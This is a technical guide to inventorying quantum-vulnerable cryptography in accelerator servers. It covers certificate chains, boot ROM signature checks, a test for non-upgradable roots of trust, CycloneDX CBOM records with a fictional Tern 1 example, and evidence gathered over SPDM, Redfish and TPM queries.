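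Device identity and certificate issuance are easy to confuse because they appear in the same certificate chain. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates for the BlueField-3. The first three come with the card's software image. NVIDIA writes the fourth into write-protected memory during production, and the card generates the last two at boot. The sixth certificate's private key signs the measurements. To move this chain to ML-DSA, NVIDIA could issue an update that replaces the first three certificates and perhaps changes the code that generates the last two, but the fourth would keep its factory signature.

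The owner of a BlueField-3 can partly work around this by installing another certificate chain alongside NVIDIA's. The external roots in the GB200 tray don't offer that option, because NVIDIA supports only certificates that lead back to its own root (NVIDIA, 2026).

Session key exchange often needs two entries, one for key agreement and one for authentication. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* explains that under SPDM 1.1, two devices can agree on a key by original or elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, which derives a shared secret from values exchanged in public. They authenticate each other separately, with an algorithm such as RSA or ECDSA. Devices that support only symmetric cryptography can use a key that both sides already hold.

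Encrypted sessions also depend on other entries in the inventory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that encrypts the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The attestation combines a report from the GPU with one from the Intel CPU, so the verifier relies on two vendors' certificate chains before any data moves.

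NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a three-level certificate chain, with a separate root, for the keys that sign the vendor's reference measurements. An attacker who could forge these signatures could make malicious firmware match the expected values. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page of the internet standards body, reproduces the signing certificate for the ConnectX-7 network card. The certificate contains a P-384 key and is valid until the end of 2039, four years after NIST's cut-off for that algorithm. This is less serious than it looks because the verifier's software performs the check, and an administrator can update that software to accept a new certificate.

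Storage encryption is the least exposed of the six functions because drives encrypt data with symmetric algorithms, which quantum computers weaken only modestly. The keys that unlock the drives deserve more attention. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 User Guide* covers TPM setup in its chapter on self-encrypting drives. If an owner protects a drive's unlocking key with an RSA key in the TPM, the TPM is the weak point, and the drive's entry should link to it. A self-encrypting drive also runs firmware, so it needs an entry for firmware verification.

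An owner should also measure progress differently for encryption and authentication, as Morgan Stern (2026) of the NSA explains in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*. A connection stays confidential if both ends use post-quantum key exchange, so once 99% of devices have migrated, about 98% of connections between random pairs are safe (0.99 × 0.99). Authentication doesn't improve as gradually, because an attacker can pose as any device in the remaining 1% to every device that still accepts the old credentials. An owner can therefore track key exchange as a percentage, but the inventory has to find every vulnerable identity key.

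### A test for non-upgradable roots

In *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the NSA says firmware signatures are urgent because the algorithm that checks them often can't change for the life of a system. "Often" leaves the owner to find out which systems. Five questions, asked in this order, settle the matter for any one check:

1. Which code performs the check?
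2. Can anyone replace that code?
3. Where does the device keep the key or its hash?
4. Does it have spare fuse slots that someone can still write to?
5. Does the ROM support a second algorithm?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

- Fixed: nobody can replace the code, and no remaining setting or slot can move it to another algorithm. This is a non-upgradable root.
- Selectable once: nobody can replace the code, but it supports another algorithm, and an unused fuse setting or slot still allows a switch. After the switch, the root is fixed.
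- Updatable: an ordinary firmware update can change the algorithm.
- Unknown: a missing answer could change the outcome.

A device usually makes several checks in a row, so the owner should start with the ROM and give each check its own entry. An updatable check later in the chain doesn't make up for a ROM check that an attacker can forge.

Replaceable code doesn't guarantee a replaceable algorithm. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security processors in cars, warns that fixed cryptographic hardware and limited protected storage can prevent a change. In Caliptra's firmware format, an ECDSA P-384 signature takes 96 bytes, an LMS signature 1,620 and an ML-DSA-87 signature 4,627. A chip with only a few hundred bytes set aside for a signature can't hold an LMS or ML-DSA-87 signature of that size, even if its firmware supports the algorithm.

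The key's location matters because it limits who can change the key. According to *Mjolnir* (2026), a root of trust keeps the key in ROM, fuses or other one-time-programmable memory. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) adds the device's firmware, where an update can replace a compromised key. If the code that reads the key is in ROM, the algorithm stays the same wherever the key is stored.

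A chip with spare key slots can't always accept new keys after it leaves the factory. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a separate security chip. *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes its slots for four P-256 keys and four SLH-DSA keys. The first slot of each kind holds a key for testing and repair, which leaves three for normal use. The factory locks the memory that contains the keys. After that, the chip can still mark a slot as provisioned or revoked, but nobody can write a new key into it, so the factory has to install every key the chip will ever accept.

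A chip can switch signature algorithms only if its ROM supports more than one. AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 and Versal Prime Series Gen 2* documentation describes a boot header that selects one of three key slots in the fuses and one of several algorithms, including RSA-4096, ECDSA on P-384 and two forms of LMS. But a new algorithm gives little protection unless the owner can also make the chip reject the old one. If the chip still accepts an ECDSA key, an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can sign a malicious image and select ECDSA in its boot header.

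The exact variant also matters. According to its FAQ, the NSA approves LMS for national security systems but not HSS, which stacks several LMS trees. AMD's header has options for both. The NSA also doesn't approve SLH-DSA for those systems, so an OpenTitan chip that uses SLH-DSA could resist attacks by a quantum computer but still not meet the NSA's rules.

Caliptra's post-quantum signature algorithm is harder to classify as fixed or selectable. The ROM can require a post-quantum signature in addition to the ECDSA one, and a fuse setting determines whether it is LMS or ML-DSA. CHIPS Alliance lists this setting as programmable in the field, but changing it alone would stop the chip from booting. The vendor's fused hash covers a description of both keys, including the type of the post-quantum key, so a different type requires a different hash. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* describes several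 hash slots, each with its own type setting. If the chipmaker has left a slot free and writable, the post-quantum algorithm can be selected once; otherwise it is fixed. The public fuse map is marked as needing an update for version 2.0, so an owner should confirm the details with the chipmaker.

A "fixed" function can still be secure. A ROM that always requires an LMS signature is fixed but as strong as LMS, and one that requires both ECDSA and LMS signatures remains secure as long as either algorithm is unbroken. The inventory should therefore record the outcome and the algorithms in separate fields, and note whether the chip requires all the signatures or accepts any one of them. It should also record how the manufacturer configured the actual chip, since manufacturers can use a design that supports two signatures without requiring both.

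NVIDIA's secure-boot page for BlueField cards leads to the outcome "unknown". It answers the first three questions: ROM code that nobody can modify checks the first code it loads, using a public key stored outside the chip, and the key's hash is in the fuses. But the page doesn't name the algorithm or mention spare slots. The ROM could support a second algorithm, so an owner can't record the outcome as "fixed" just because the ROM can't change. A command on the card returns "GA SECURED" if secure boot is on, but that doesn't show whether the ROM supports a second algorithm.

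### Counting devices and records

Take a simplified server with 8 GPUs, 4 switches, 2 CPUs, 8 network cards, 1 management controller and 1 TPM. That makes 24 devices of 6 types. Suppose the owner records four functions for each type: firmware verification, device identity, certificate issuance and session key exchange. The inventory then has 6 × 4 = 24 type-level records. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of devices.)

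A fleet of 1,000 such servers contains 24,000 devices but needs only the 24 type-level records. Recording every function of every device separately would take 96,000 entries, nearly all of them copies, and someone would have to correct thousands of them whenever a vendor disclosed a new fact about one chip model. Each device still needs its own short entry with its serial number, type, firmware version and anything particular to it, such as a revoked key slot or a certificate the owner installed.

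This works only if all devices of a type have the same cryptography, which a product name doesn't guarantee. OpenTitan's makers can load different keys into the same chip for different product configurations. Caliptra reserves a fuse field for the chip's stepping (its silicon revision), and a new stepping can bring a new boot ROM. If half the GPUs in the fleet came from a later stepping with a different ROM, the owner would have 7 types and 28 records for the same 24,000 devices.

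The real DGX H100 has more devices than the example. Its two extra network cards, eight self-encrypting drives and two boot drives bring the total to 36. The self-encrypting drives also add a new device type and a new function, storage encryption.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to copy the algorithm from a device's certificate into the entry for firmware verification. NVIDIA's page on the GB200 switch tray lists ECDSA on P-384 for all five external roots of trust and the TPM, which use it to sign measurements. The boot check uses the vendor's key, which could be for a different algorithm, such as RSA or LMS. An owner who records P-384 for both functions may later replace safe chips or keep unsafe ones.

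Owners can also miss a second root of trust on the same board. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), citing an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, describes how GPUs that support confidential computing boot. If the board has an external root-of-trust chip, both that chip and the GPU's own boot ROM authenticate the firmware of the first processor to start inside the GPU. The same GPU model can therefore have one root of trust on one board and two on another, so the inventory entry has to specify the board.

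The second root of trust also reduces the risk, because malicious firmware has to pass both checks. An external chip with a post-quantum algorithm would therefore partly make up for a fixed ECDSA check in the GPU. It protects much less against someone with physical access. CHIPS Alliance notes that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate root-of-trust chip by inserting a device on the wires to the flash memory. A cloud customer worried about remote attackers could rely on the external chip to some extent, but a government checking up on a chip's owner should rely on it very little.

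Shor's algorithm threatens RSA and the original, non-elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman as well as elliptic-curve cryptography. After the announcements of December 2026, many owners will search for elliptic curves first, and some may stop there. A search for curve names would miss a Versal chip set to RSA-4096, any TPM identity that uses RSA-2048, and SPDM sessions that use the original form of Diffie-Hellman.

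An inventory needs to list the algorithms a device supports as well as the version of the standard it implements. The TPM 2.0 specification now includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), a chip gains them only if its manufacturer releases new firmware. Two servers can therefore both have a "TPM 2.0" when only one can produce a post-quantum signature.

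## Recording hardware in a cryptographic bill of materials

A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) puts an owner's record of what each device uses its keys for into a standard form that programs can read and compare. If the owner and the chip vendor each kept a spreadsheet instead, the columns would differ and someone would have to match them by hand. The most developed form of CBOM is part of CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials format maintained by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. CycloneDX has fields for an accelerator's algorithms, keys and certificates, but none for whether anyone can change the algorithm.

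### From IBM's schema to ECMA-424

IBM wrote the first CBOM schema as an extension of CycloneDX 1.4. OWASP made cryptography part of CycloneDX itself with version 1.6 in April 2024, and credits IBM in the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to CBOM*. Version 1.7 followed in October 2025. According to OWASP's announcement, it added a standard list of algorithm families, a list of elliptic curves, and citations, which record who supplied a piece of information.

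The standards body Ecma International publishes CycloneDX as ECMA-424. The first edition, from June 2024, corresponds to version 1.6. The second edition corresponds to version 1.7, which Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025) dates to 10 December 2025. A contract that specifies only "ECMA-424", without giving an edition, therefore does not establish whether the supplier must use the newer fields.

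CycloneDX records are usually written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A separate JSON Schema file defines the permitted fields and values so that a program can check a record. Ecma International treats this schema as the standard's reference implementation.

### The four types of cryptographic asset

Every item in a CycloneDX file is a component with a type, such as `device`, `firmware` or `library`. Cryptography has the type `cryptographic-asset`. A component of this type has a `cryptoProperties` block, whose only required field, `assetType`, takes one of four values.

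| Asset type | Main fields | Example in an accelerator server |
|---|---|---|
| `algorithm` | Family, parameter set, curve, security levels | ECDSA on P-384 |
| `certificate` | Subject, issuer, validity dates, state | A GPU's device identity certificate |
| `protocol` | Type, version, cipher suites | SPDM |
| `related-crypto-material` | Kind of material, state, size, protection | The firmware verification key, or its hash in the fuses |

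`primitive` records what an algorithm does, such as signing or hashing, and `algorithmFamily` records its general name, such as ECDSA or LMS. The variant goes in `parameterSetIdentifier`, which is 87 for ML-DSA-87. Elliptic-curve algorithms also use `ellipticCurve`. `cryptoFunctions` separates signing from verifying, which matters for a boot ROM that only verifies.

Two numbers describe an algorithm's strength. `classicalSecurityLevel` is its strength in bits against ordinary computers, about 192 for P-384. `nistQuantumSecurityLevel` is NIST's category for strength against quantum computers. A value of 0 means the algorithm meets none of the categories, as is the case for ECDSA on every curve.

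Searching for level 0 can miss quantum-vulnerable algorithms, because the field is optional, and can also flag safe ones. An example in the second edition of OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM* lists a hybrid of ML-KEM-1024 and an elliptic-curve algorithm at level 0, although ML-KEM-1024 alone has level 5. A boot ROM that requires both an ECDSA and an LMS signature could be given the same misleading level.

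Some hardware does not fit the CycloneDX schema well. The schema's list of protocol types includes TLS, SSH and several 5G protocols but not SPDM, so an SPDM entry has to use the type `other` and put "SPDM" in its name. The list of implementation platforms includes x86 and Arm processors but no GPUs. There is also no component type for a boot ROM. CycloneDX recommends one component for a physical device and another for its firmware, so the ROM is recorded as `firmware`, which many readers will take to mean that it can be updated.

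It is also hard to record that a detail is unknown. The `primitive` field accepts `unknown`, but `algorithmFamily` and `ellipticCurve` do not. NVIDIA's secure-boot page for BlueField cards doesn't name the algorithm the ROM uses, so anyone relying on that page would have to leave both fields out. A later reader couldn't tell whether that person had looked for the algorithm and failed to find it, or had never looked.

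### Names for algorithms and curves

Before CycloneDX 1.7, tools could describe the same algorithm in different words. *Advancing Cryptographic Transparency* (Hess, 2025) gives examples from Hess's work at IBM. "RSA" may refer to signing or encryption, each with several variants. "ML-DSA" doesn't specify the parameter set or whether the signer used the separate HashML-DSA variant. CycloneDX built its registry of names after government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure found that inconsistent names made policy checks and comparisons between organisations harder.

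The registry has a naming pattern for each family. For ECDSA, the pattern is the family, then the curve, then the hash function, which gives "ECDSA-P-384-SHA-384" for a typical firmware check. The curve and hash function are optional, so "ECDSA" alone also fits, and a buyer who needs to know the curve has to ask for it.

A curve can still have several valid names. CycloneDX's *Cryptographic Algorithm Family Definitions* (2026) allows `nist/P-256`, `secg/secp256r1` and `x962/prime256v1` for the same curve. An owner who searched only for `nist/P-256` after the December 2026 announcements would have missed every record that used either of the other names. The registry gives all three names the same object identifier (OID), a number that standards bodies assign to an algorithm or curve, so a search program can treat them as one.

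The program has to read `ellipticCurve` and look up the aliases, because the `oid` field in each record doesn't reliably identify the curve. In one of OWASP's examples for an elliptic-curve algorithm, that field contains the curve's OID, but in another it contains the OID for ECDSA with SHA-256, which doesn't specify a curve.

The registry also has no naming pattern for HSS, the multi-tree variant of LMS that the NSA doesn't approve. This gap affects boot ROMs, where recording only the family `LMS` could make a non-compliant chip look compliant.

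SPDX, the other widely used format for software bills of materials, has started by standardising only how algorithms are named. Its *SPDX Cryptographic Algorithm List* (2026) gives each algorithm a short identifier, a full name, an OID, a class and references. The list follows the model of the SPDX licence list, which gives software licences standard short names. SCANOSS, a company that makes tools for analysing software, plans to base its open dataset for detecting algorithms on the list, according to *Introducing the SPDX Cryptographic Algorithm List* (2025).

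In February 2026, eight months into work on its cryptographic algorithm list, the SPDX group compared the list with the CycloneDX definitions, which then covered 80 algorithm families and 254 curve variants. The group chose to concentrate on the algorithms most relevant to standards bodies (*SPDX Cryptographic Algorithm List report* (2026)). A shorter list is easier to maintain and would still cover most firmware signatures. But its fields describe only algorithms and can't record that a particular chip holds the hash of a particular key, so an owner who uses SPDX for software would still need something like CycloneDX for the hardware.

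### Implementing an algorithm and using it

A chip may be able to run an algorithm that it never uses. IBM's schema recorded this distinction with two kinds of link, "implements" and "uses", and OWASP kept those words in the 2024 guide. The corresponding fields in CycloneDX 1.6 and 1.7 are `provides` and `dependsOn`. If a component `provides` an algorithm, it contains a working implementation, but according to CycloneDX, that implementation isn't necessarily used. If a component `dependsOn` an algorithm, the component needs that algorithm in order to work.

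The boot ROM in AMD's Versal chips, for example, provides RSA, ECDSA and LMS, but on a board set up for LMS, the boot process depends only on LMS. An owner therefore needs both the `dependsOn` links, which show what the fleet relies on today, and the `provides` links, which show what else the owner, or an attacker, might be able to select.

CycloneDX requires a component without dependencies to have an empty entry in the list of links. If a component has no entry, it recommends that tools treat the component's dependencies as unknown rather than assume it has none. A separate section of the file, `compositions`, can mark a set of links as complete, incomplete or unknown.

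### A record for one fictional accelerator

Suppose a company called Larch Silicon makes an accelerator called the Tern 1. Its boot ROM checks firmware with ECDSA on P-384, and its fuses hold the hash of the firmware verification key. According to the vendor's security guide, the ROM accepts no other algorithm and has no spare key slot. A dedicated circuit does the elliptic-curve calculations. Later firmware uses the same circuit to sign attestations with the device identity key, but an update could switch that firmware to another algorithm.

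The record below describes the chip model. Each chip's own short entry would hold its certificate's serial number and fingerprint.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:5f0c1c52-8a4e-4d0b-9a37-2b6de1f4c901",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z",
    "authors": [
      { "bom-ref": "recorder", "name": "Fleet inventory team" }
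    ],
    "component": {
      "type": "device",
      "bom-ref": "chip",
      "name": "Tern 1",
      "version": "A0",
      "manufacturer": { "bom-ref": "vendor", "name": "Larch Silicon" }
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "firmware",
      "bom-ref": "boot-rom",
      "name": "Tern 1 boot ROM",
      "version": "A0"
    },
    {
      "type": "cryptographic-asset",
      "bom-ref": "p384",
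      "name": "ECDSA-P-384-SHA-384",
      "cryptoProperties": {
        "assetType": "algorithm",
        "algorithmProperties": {
          "primitive": "signature",
          "algorithmFamily": "ECDSA",
          "ellipticCurve": "nist/P-384",
          "executionEnvironment": "hardware",
          "cryptoFunctions": ["sign", "verify"],
          "classicalSecurityLevel": 192,
          "nistQuantumSecurityLevel": 0
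        },
        "oid": "1.2.840.10045.4.3.3"
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "cryptographic-asset",
      "bom-ref": "firmware-key",
      "name": "Firmware verification key",
      "cryptoProperties": {
        "assetType": "related-crypto-material",
        "relatedCryptoMaterialProperties": {
          "type": "public-key",
          "state": "active",
          "size": 384,
          "securedBy": { "mechanism": "Hash in fuses" },
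          "relatedCryptographicAssets": [
            { "type": "algorithm", "ref": "p384" }
          ]
        }
      },
      "properties": [
        { "name": "fleet:outcome", "value": "fixed" },
        { "name": "fleet:changeable-by", "value": "nobody" },
        { "name": "fleet:confidence", "value": "0.8" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "cryptographic-asset",
      "bom-ref": "identity-key",
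      "name": "Device identity public key",
      "cryptoProperties": {
        "assetType": "related-crypto-material",
        "relatedCryptoMaterialProperties": {
          "type": "public-key",
          "state": "active",
          "size": 384,
          "relatedCryptographicAssets": [
            { "type": "algorithm", "ref": "p384" }
          ]
        }
      },
      "properties": [
        { "name": "fleet:outcome", "value": "updatable" },
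        { "name": "fleet:changeable-by", "value": "Larch Silicon" },
        { "name": "fleet:confidence", "value": "0.6" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "cryptographic-asset",
      "bom-ref": "identity-certificate",
      "name": "Device identity certificate",
      "cryptoProperties": {
        "assetType": "certificate",
        "certificateProperties": {
          "issuerName": "CN = Larch Silicon Device CA",
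          "certificateFormat": "X.509",
          "relatedCryptographicAssets": [
            { "type": "algorithm", "ref": "p384" },
            { "type": "publicKey", "ref": "identity-key" }
          ]
        }
      }
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {
      "ref": "chip",
      "dependsOn": ["boot-rom", "identity-certificate"],
      "provides": ["p384"]
    },
    { "ref": "boot-rom", "dependsOn": ["firmware-key", "p384"] },
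    { "ref": "firmware-key", "dependsOn": ["p384"] },
    { "ref": "identity-key", "dependsOn": ["p384"] },
    {
      "ref": "identity-certificate",
      "dependsOn": ["identity-key", "p384"]
    },
    { "ref": "p384" }
  ],
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "complete", "dependencies": ["boot-rom"] },
    { "aggregate": "incomplete", "dependencies": ["chip"] }
  ],
  "citations": [
    {
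      "pointers": [
        "/components/1/cryptoProperties/algorithmProperties/ellipticCurve"
      ],
      "timestamp": "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z",
      "attributedTo": "vendor",
      "note": "Stated in the vendor's security guide"
    },
    {
      "pointers": ["/components/2/properties/0/value"],
      "timestamp": "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z",
      "attributedTo": "recorder",
      "note": "Inferred: the guide rules out other algorithms and keys"
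    }
  ]
}
```

Each component has a `bom-ref`, an identifier that other parts of the file use to refer to it. A program can start from the chip and follow `dependsOn` to the boot ROM, then to the firmware verification key, then to P-384. The entries for the keys and the certificate also list their algorithms in `relatedCryptographicAssets`. This repeats some of the links so that a tool that reads only the cryptographic entries can still find them.

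The two keys share one algorithm entry, so the three `fleet:` properties are on the keys. Marking the algorithm as fixed would wrongly mark the identity key as fixed too. A stricter record would give the certificate's signature a separate algorithm entry, because the vendor computes that signature on its own machines, not on the chip.

All the field names in the record are in the version 1.7 schema, as are the values wherever the schema restricts them. The `fleet:` names are the recorder's own. Passing a schema check doesn't make a record correct, however, as some of OWASP's examples show:

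- The hardware example in the guide describes a security module whose processor `provides` three algorithms. The links use the algorithms' names, but the algorithm entries have no `bom-ref`, so the links lead nowhere. The schema accepts any non-empty text as a link.
- Another example puts ML-KEM-768 in the ML-DSA family, which passes because ML-DSA is a permitted value.
- A key example from CycloneDX, labelled as version 1.7, links the key to its algorithm through `algorithmRef`, which version 1.7 keeps only for compatibility. The replacement is `relatedCryptographicAssets`.

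An owner who receives CBOMs from vendors should therefore also check that every link has a target and that each algorithm's name matches its family.

### Recording that an algorithm is fixed

The standard field closest to "fixed in silicon" is `executionEnvironment`, which accepts the value `hardware`. The field describes how the chip runs an algorithm, so an owner can't infer from it whether the algorithm is replaceable. In the Tern 1, `hardware` applies both to the boot ROM's check, which nobody can change, and to the attestation signature, which an update can change. Conversely, a boot ROM can do elliptic-curve arithmetic in ordinary code, without any special circuit, and its algorithm is still permanent.

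In the example, the `compositions` section marks the boot ROM's dependencies as complete, which suggests that the ROM has no second algorithm. It doesn't show that the ROM's code is permanent.

The schema rejects fields it doesn't define in `cryptoProperties`, so a recorder can't add one called `fixedInSilicon` there. Added information has to go in custom `properties`, each of which pairs a text name with a text value. In the example, `fleet:outcome` holds the result of the test for a non-upgradable root, and `fleet:changeable-by` names whoever can make the change.

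Recording confidence is harder. A component's `evidence` section can give a confidence score from 0 to 1 and the method behind it, such as binary analysis, but the score applies only to fields that identify the component, such as its name, version or hash. A recorder who is 80% sure that the boot ROM uses ECDSA-P-384-SHA-384 could attach a score of 0.8 to the algorithm's name, but a reader might think this meant the recorder was 80% sure the name was correct.

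The `declarations` section can express more. A recorder can write a claim about a component, such as "no update can change the algorithm that checks this chip's firmware", and attach reasoning, evidence and counter-evidence. An attestation (here a signed or unsigned statement by an assessor, not a message from a chip) then links the claim to a requirement and gives a confidence score with an explanation. The recorder has to define the requirement first, and programs can't easily compare claims written as free text. The extra work is reasonable for a few dozen chip models, and worthwhile where sources disagree, because the record can include the evidence on both sides.

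Citations record who supplied each fact. The two in the Tern 1 record show that the vendor stated the curve and the recorder inferred that the algorithm is fixed. Without them, a later reader might attribute the inference to the vendor. A citation has a date and a note, and its author can sign it, but it has no field for a confidence score, so the example keeps the score in a custom property.

The citations in the example identify fields by position, counting from zero, so `/components/2` is the third component in the list. If someone inserts an entry above it, the citation will refer to the wrong component, and the file may still pass the schema check. CycloneDX also allows search expressions that find a component by its `bom-ref`. These are safer in files that several tools edit, which are the files OWASP introduced citations for.

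A record should also show which stage of the product's life it describes. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has a `design` phase for planned components and an `operations` phase for running systems. A chip vendor could draw up a CBOM from its architecture documents before the first chip exists, and include fuse layouts and ROM algorithms that scanners can't detect on a finished server. But this record describes what the designers intended, so the owner still has to check it against the product as shipped.

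### When organisations choose different names

Suppose the owner of the Tern 1 fleet buys another company whose records use the property `rom:upgradable` with the values "yes" and "no". Both sets of files are valid, but a search for `fleet:outcome` with the value "fixed" finds nothing in the second set, so the owner may conclude that the acquired chips have no fixed roots.

A translation table can fix the names but not always the meanings. The second company's "no" might cover every chip whose ROM code is permanent, including some that could still switch to LMS through an unused fuse setting. If the owner translates every "no" as "fixed", the company may replace chips it could have kept. If the owner translates it as "unknown", someone has to investigate each model again, even though whoever recorded the "no" probably knew the answer but had no field for it.

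Spelling mistakes cause similar trouble. The schema accepts any text as a property's value, so "fixxed" passes validation, but a search for "fixed" misses it.

CycloneDX maintains a public list of property names, the Property Taxonomy, to reduce such problems. It already includes hardware names such as `cdx:device:quantity`, which records the number of identical parts. Organisations can also use their own names without registering them. A small set of shared names for changeability, with defined values, would solve most of the problem without a new version of the standard. Until one exists, an owner can publish its own definitions and ask suppliers to use them.

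### Linking to hardware and firmware lists

One CycloneDX file can list physical parts, firmware and cryptography together, as the Tern 1 record does, but different people often write these lists. The server maker knows which chips are on the board, and the chip vendor knows what the boot ROM checks. The vendor may also want to restrict who sees the cryptographic details.

CycloneDX joins separate files with BOM-Links. A BOM-Link is an address made of a file's serial number, its version and, optionally, the `bom-ref` of one component. A server maker's hardware bill of materials (HBOM) could list eight Tern 1 chips and point to the record above:

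```json
{
  "type": "device",
  "name": "Tern 1",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "cdx:device:quantity", "value": "8" }
  ],
  "externalReferences": [
    {
      "type": "bom",
      "url": "urn:cdx:5f0c1c52-8a4e-4d0b-9a37-2b6de1f4c901/1#chip"
    }
  ]
}
```

The 1 before the `#` is the version of the CBOM. If the vendor corrects the record, the new file should become version 2, but the HBOM will still point to version 1. Someone has to update the link, or the owner's software has to look for newer versions with the same serial number. Otherwise, an owner could keep trusting a record that the vendor has withdrawn.

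Splitting the files also limits which dependencies can be recorded. According to the schema, `dependsOn` and `provides` refer to components in the same file, so a chip listed only in the HBOM can't be recorded as depending on a key listed only in the CBOM. The external reference shows that another file describes the chip, but not which keys in that file the chip needs. The Tern 1 record avoids this by including its own entry for the chip, which the HBOM can link to. The same approach works for firmware. A package's entry can link to the CBOM, where a second entry for the package depends on the key that verifies it.

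CISA published an HBOM framework in September 2023 to give buyers and vendors a consistent way to name and describe physical components. The framework is voluntary and is meant mainly to help buyers assess supply-chain risks, such as those related to a part's origin. An HBOM that follows it can identify the exact accelerator on a board, but a CBOM is still needed to record the algorithm in the boot ROM.

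## Collecting evidence from running machines

A fleet owner can fill in much of a CBOM without asking suppliers. Many recent network cards, CPUs and accelerators return their certificates when queried, and scanning tools can find cryptography in firmware images, software and network traffic. The main gap is the boot ROM, because these queries don't show which algorithm it uses to check firmware.

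### Querying devices over SPDM

Under the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), maintained by the industry group DMTF, every SPDM exchange starts with the same three requests. The collector, often the server's BMC, requests the SPDM versions the device supports, then its capabilities, then the algorithms to use. The capabilities response belongs in the inventory because it shows whether the device has certificates and can sign its measurements.

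In the third request, `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS`, the collector lists algorithms and the device picks one of each type, such as one signature algorithm and one hash function, so the reply doesn't show everything the device supports. If a device supports both P-256 and P-384 and picks P-384, an owner searching for P-256 will miss that device. The collector can avoid this by opening a new connection for each algorithm and offering only that one. A device that doesn't support it returns a selection of zero. SPDM 1.4 also defines a block in which a device can list every algorithm it supports.

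The signature algorithm chosen for a connection also limits which certificates the collector sees. A device can store certificate chains in up to eight slots, and `GET_CERTIFICATE` returns the chain from one of them. Slot 0 normally comes filled, and a server maker or owner can fill others. But if a device has selected RSA for a connection, it may report only the slots that can produce an RSA signature, even if another slot holds an ECDSA chain. DMTF (2025) announced post-quantum support for SPDM in June 2025, but version 1.4 still allows only one signature algorithm per connection. If a device has both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA identity, the collector therefore has to query it twice.

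Each certificate in a chain names the algorithm for its public key and the algorithm its issuer used to sign it. The collector uses the key in the last certificate, called the leaf, to fill in the inventory entry for device identity, and the issuers' signatures to fill in the entry for certificate issuance. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the collector should also send a challenge or ask for signed measurements. The device can answer either request only by using its private key.

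### Redfish, TPMs and CPUs

Sending SPDM messages directly to a device usually requires access to the server's internal management bus. Redfish, another DMTF standard, lets an administrator get much of the same information from the BMC over the network. On a BlueField card, the `ComponentIntegrity` collection lists the card's two roots of trust, and further requests return the certificate chain and signed measurements of each. The caller supplies a 32-byte random number with each measurement request. NVIDIA notes that the BMC logs each of these requests, so an owner who plans to query thousands of cards should warn whoever monitors the logs.

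Redfish can return less information than a direct SPDM query. BlueField's Redfish interface supports only slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's own certificate chain, so an inventory based only on Redfish would miss any chain the owner installed.

A TPM has an endorsement key, which its manufacturer certifies. The certificate identifies the manufacturer and the key's algorithm, and many TPMs have one certificate for RSA-2048 and another for P-256. A different key may sign the TPM's attestations. In the TPM of NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, for example, the endorsement key can only decrypt, and a separate attestation key signs the TPM's reports. NVIDIA certifies the attestation key through its own root, an intermediate authority for TPMs and an authority at the factory. The inventory therefore needs two entries for certificate issuance, one for the TPM manufacturer and one for NVIDIA.

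A TPM can also list the algorithms it implements, so an owner can check whether a chip supports ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Version 185 of the TPM specification added support for both, according to *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (Milburn, 2026).

Server CPUs that support confidential computing have their own attestation keys. Software in a protected virtual machine requests a signed report from the CPU, and AMD or Intel provides the certificate for the signing key, which uses the P-384 curve for AMD and P-256 for Intel. The certificate shows the security version of the CPU's firmware.

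| Query | What it returns | What it adds to the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM capabilities | Whether the device has certificates and can sign | Whether the device can prove its identity |
| SPDM algorithm negotiation | One algorithm of each type | Algorithms for signing measurements and, if supported, for session key exchange |
| SPDM `GET_CERTIFICATE` | The certificate chain in one slot | Device identity and certificate issuance |
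| SPDM `GET_MEASUREMENTS` | Hashes of firmware and settings | The firmware version, after comparison with the vendor's list |
| Redfish `ComponentIntegrity` | Roots of trust, their chains and signed measurements | A list of roots of trust, and the same fields as SPDM |
| TPM endorsement certificate | The endorsement key and the manufacturer's signature | The TPM's manufacturer and its endorsement algorithm |
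| CPU attestation certificate | The CPU's signing key and firmware security version | The CPU's identity algorithm and issuer |

None of these queries fills the entry for firmware verification.

### The certificates on a BlueField-3

NVIDIA (2025) lists SHA-384 and P-384 as the SPDM algorithms for its network devices, including the BlueField-3 card. The listed capabilities cover certificates, challenges and signed measurements, but not key exchange. An owner can therefore record that the card doesn't set up encrypted sessions over SPDM, although software on the card may still set them up in other ways. The card uses SPDM 1.1, which has no post-quantum signatures, so it can't negotiate ML-DSA unless an update adds a newer version of SPDM.

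Two of the card's six certificates, labelled L1 to L6 in order from NVIDIA's root, also contain firmware hashes.

| Certificate | When it reaches the card | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | With the card's software image | The link to NVIDIA's root |
| L4 | During production, in write-protected memory | The card's permanent link to that chain |
| L5 | At each boot, in volatile memory | A hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware |
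| L6 | At each boot, in volatile memory | A hash of the runtime firmware, and the key that signs measurements |

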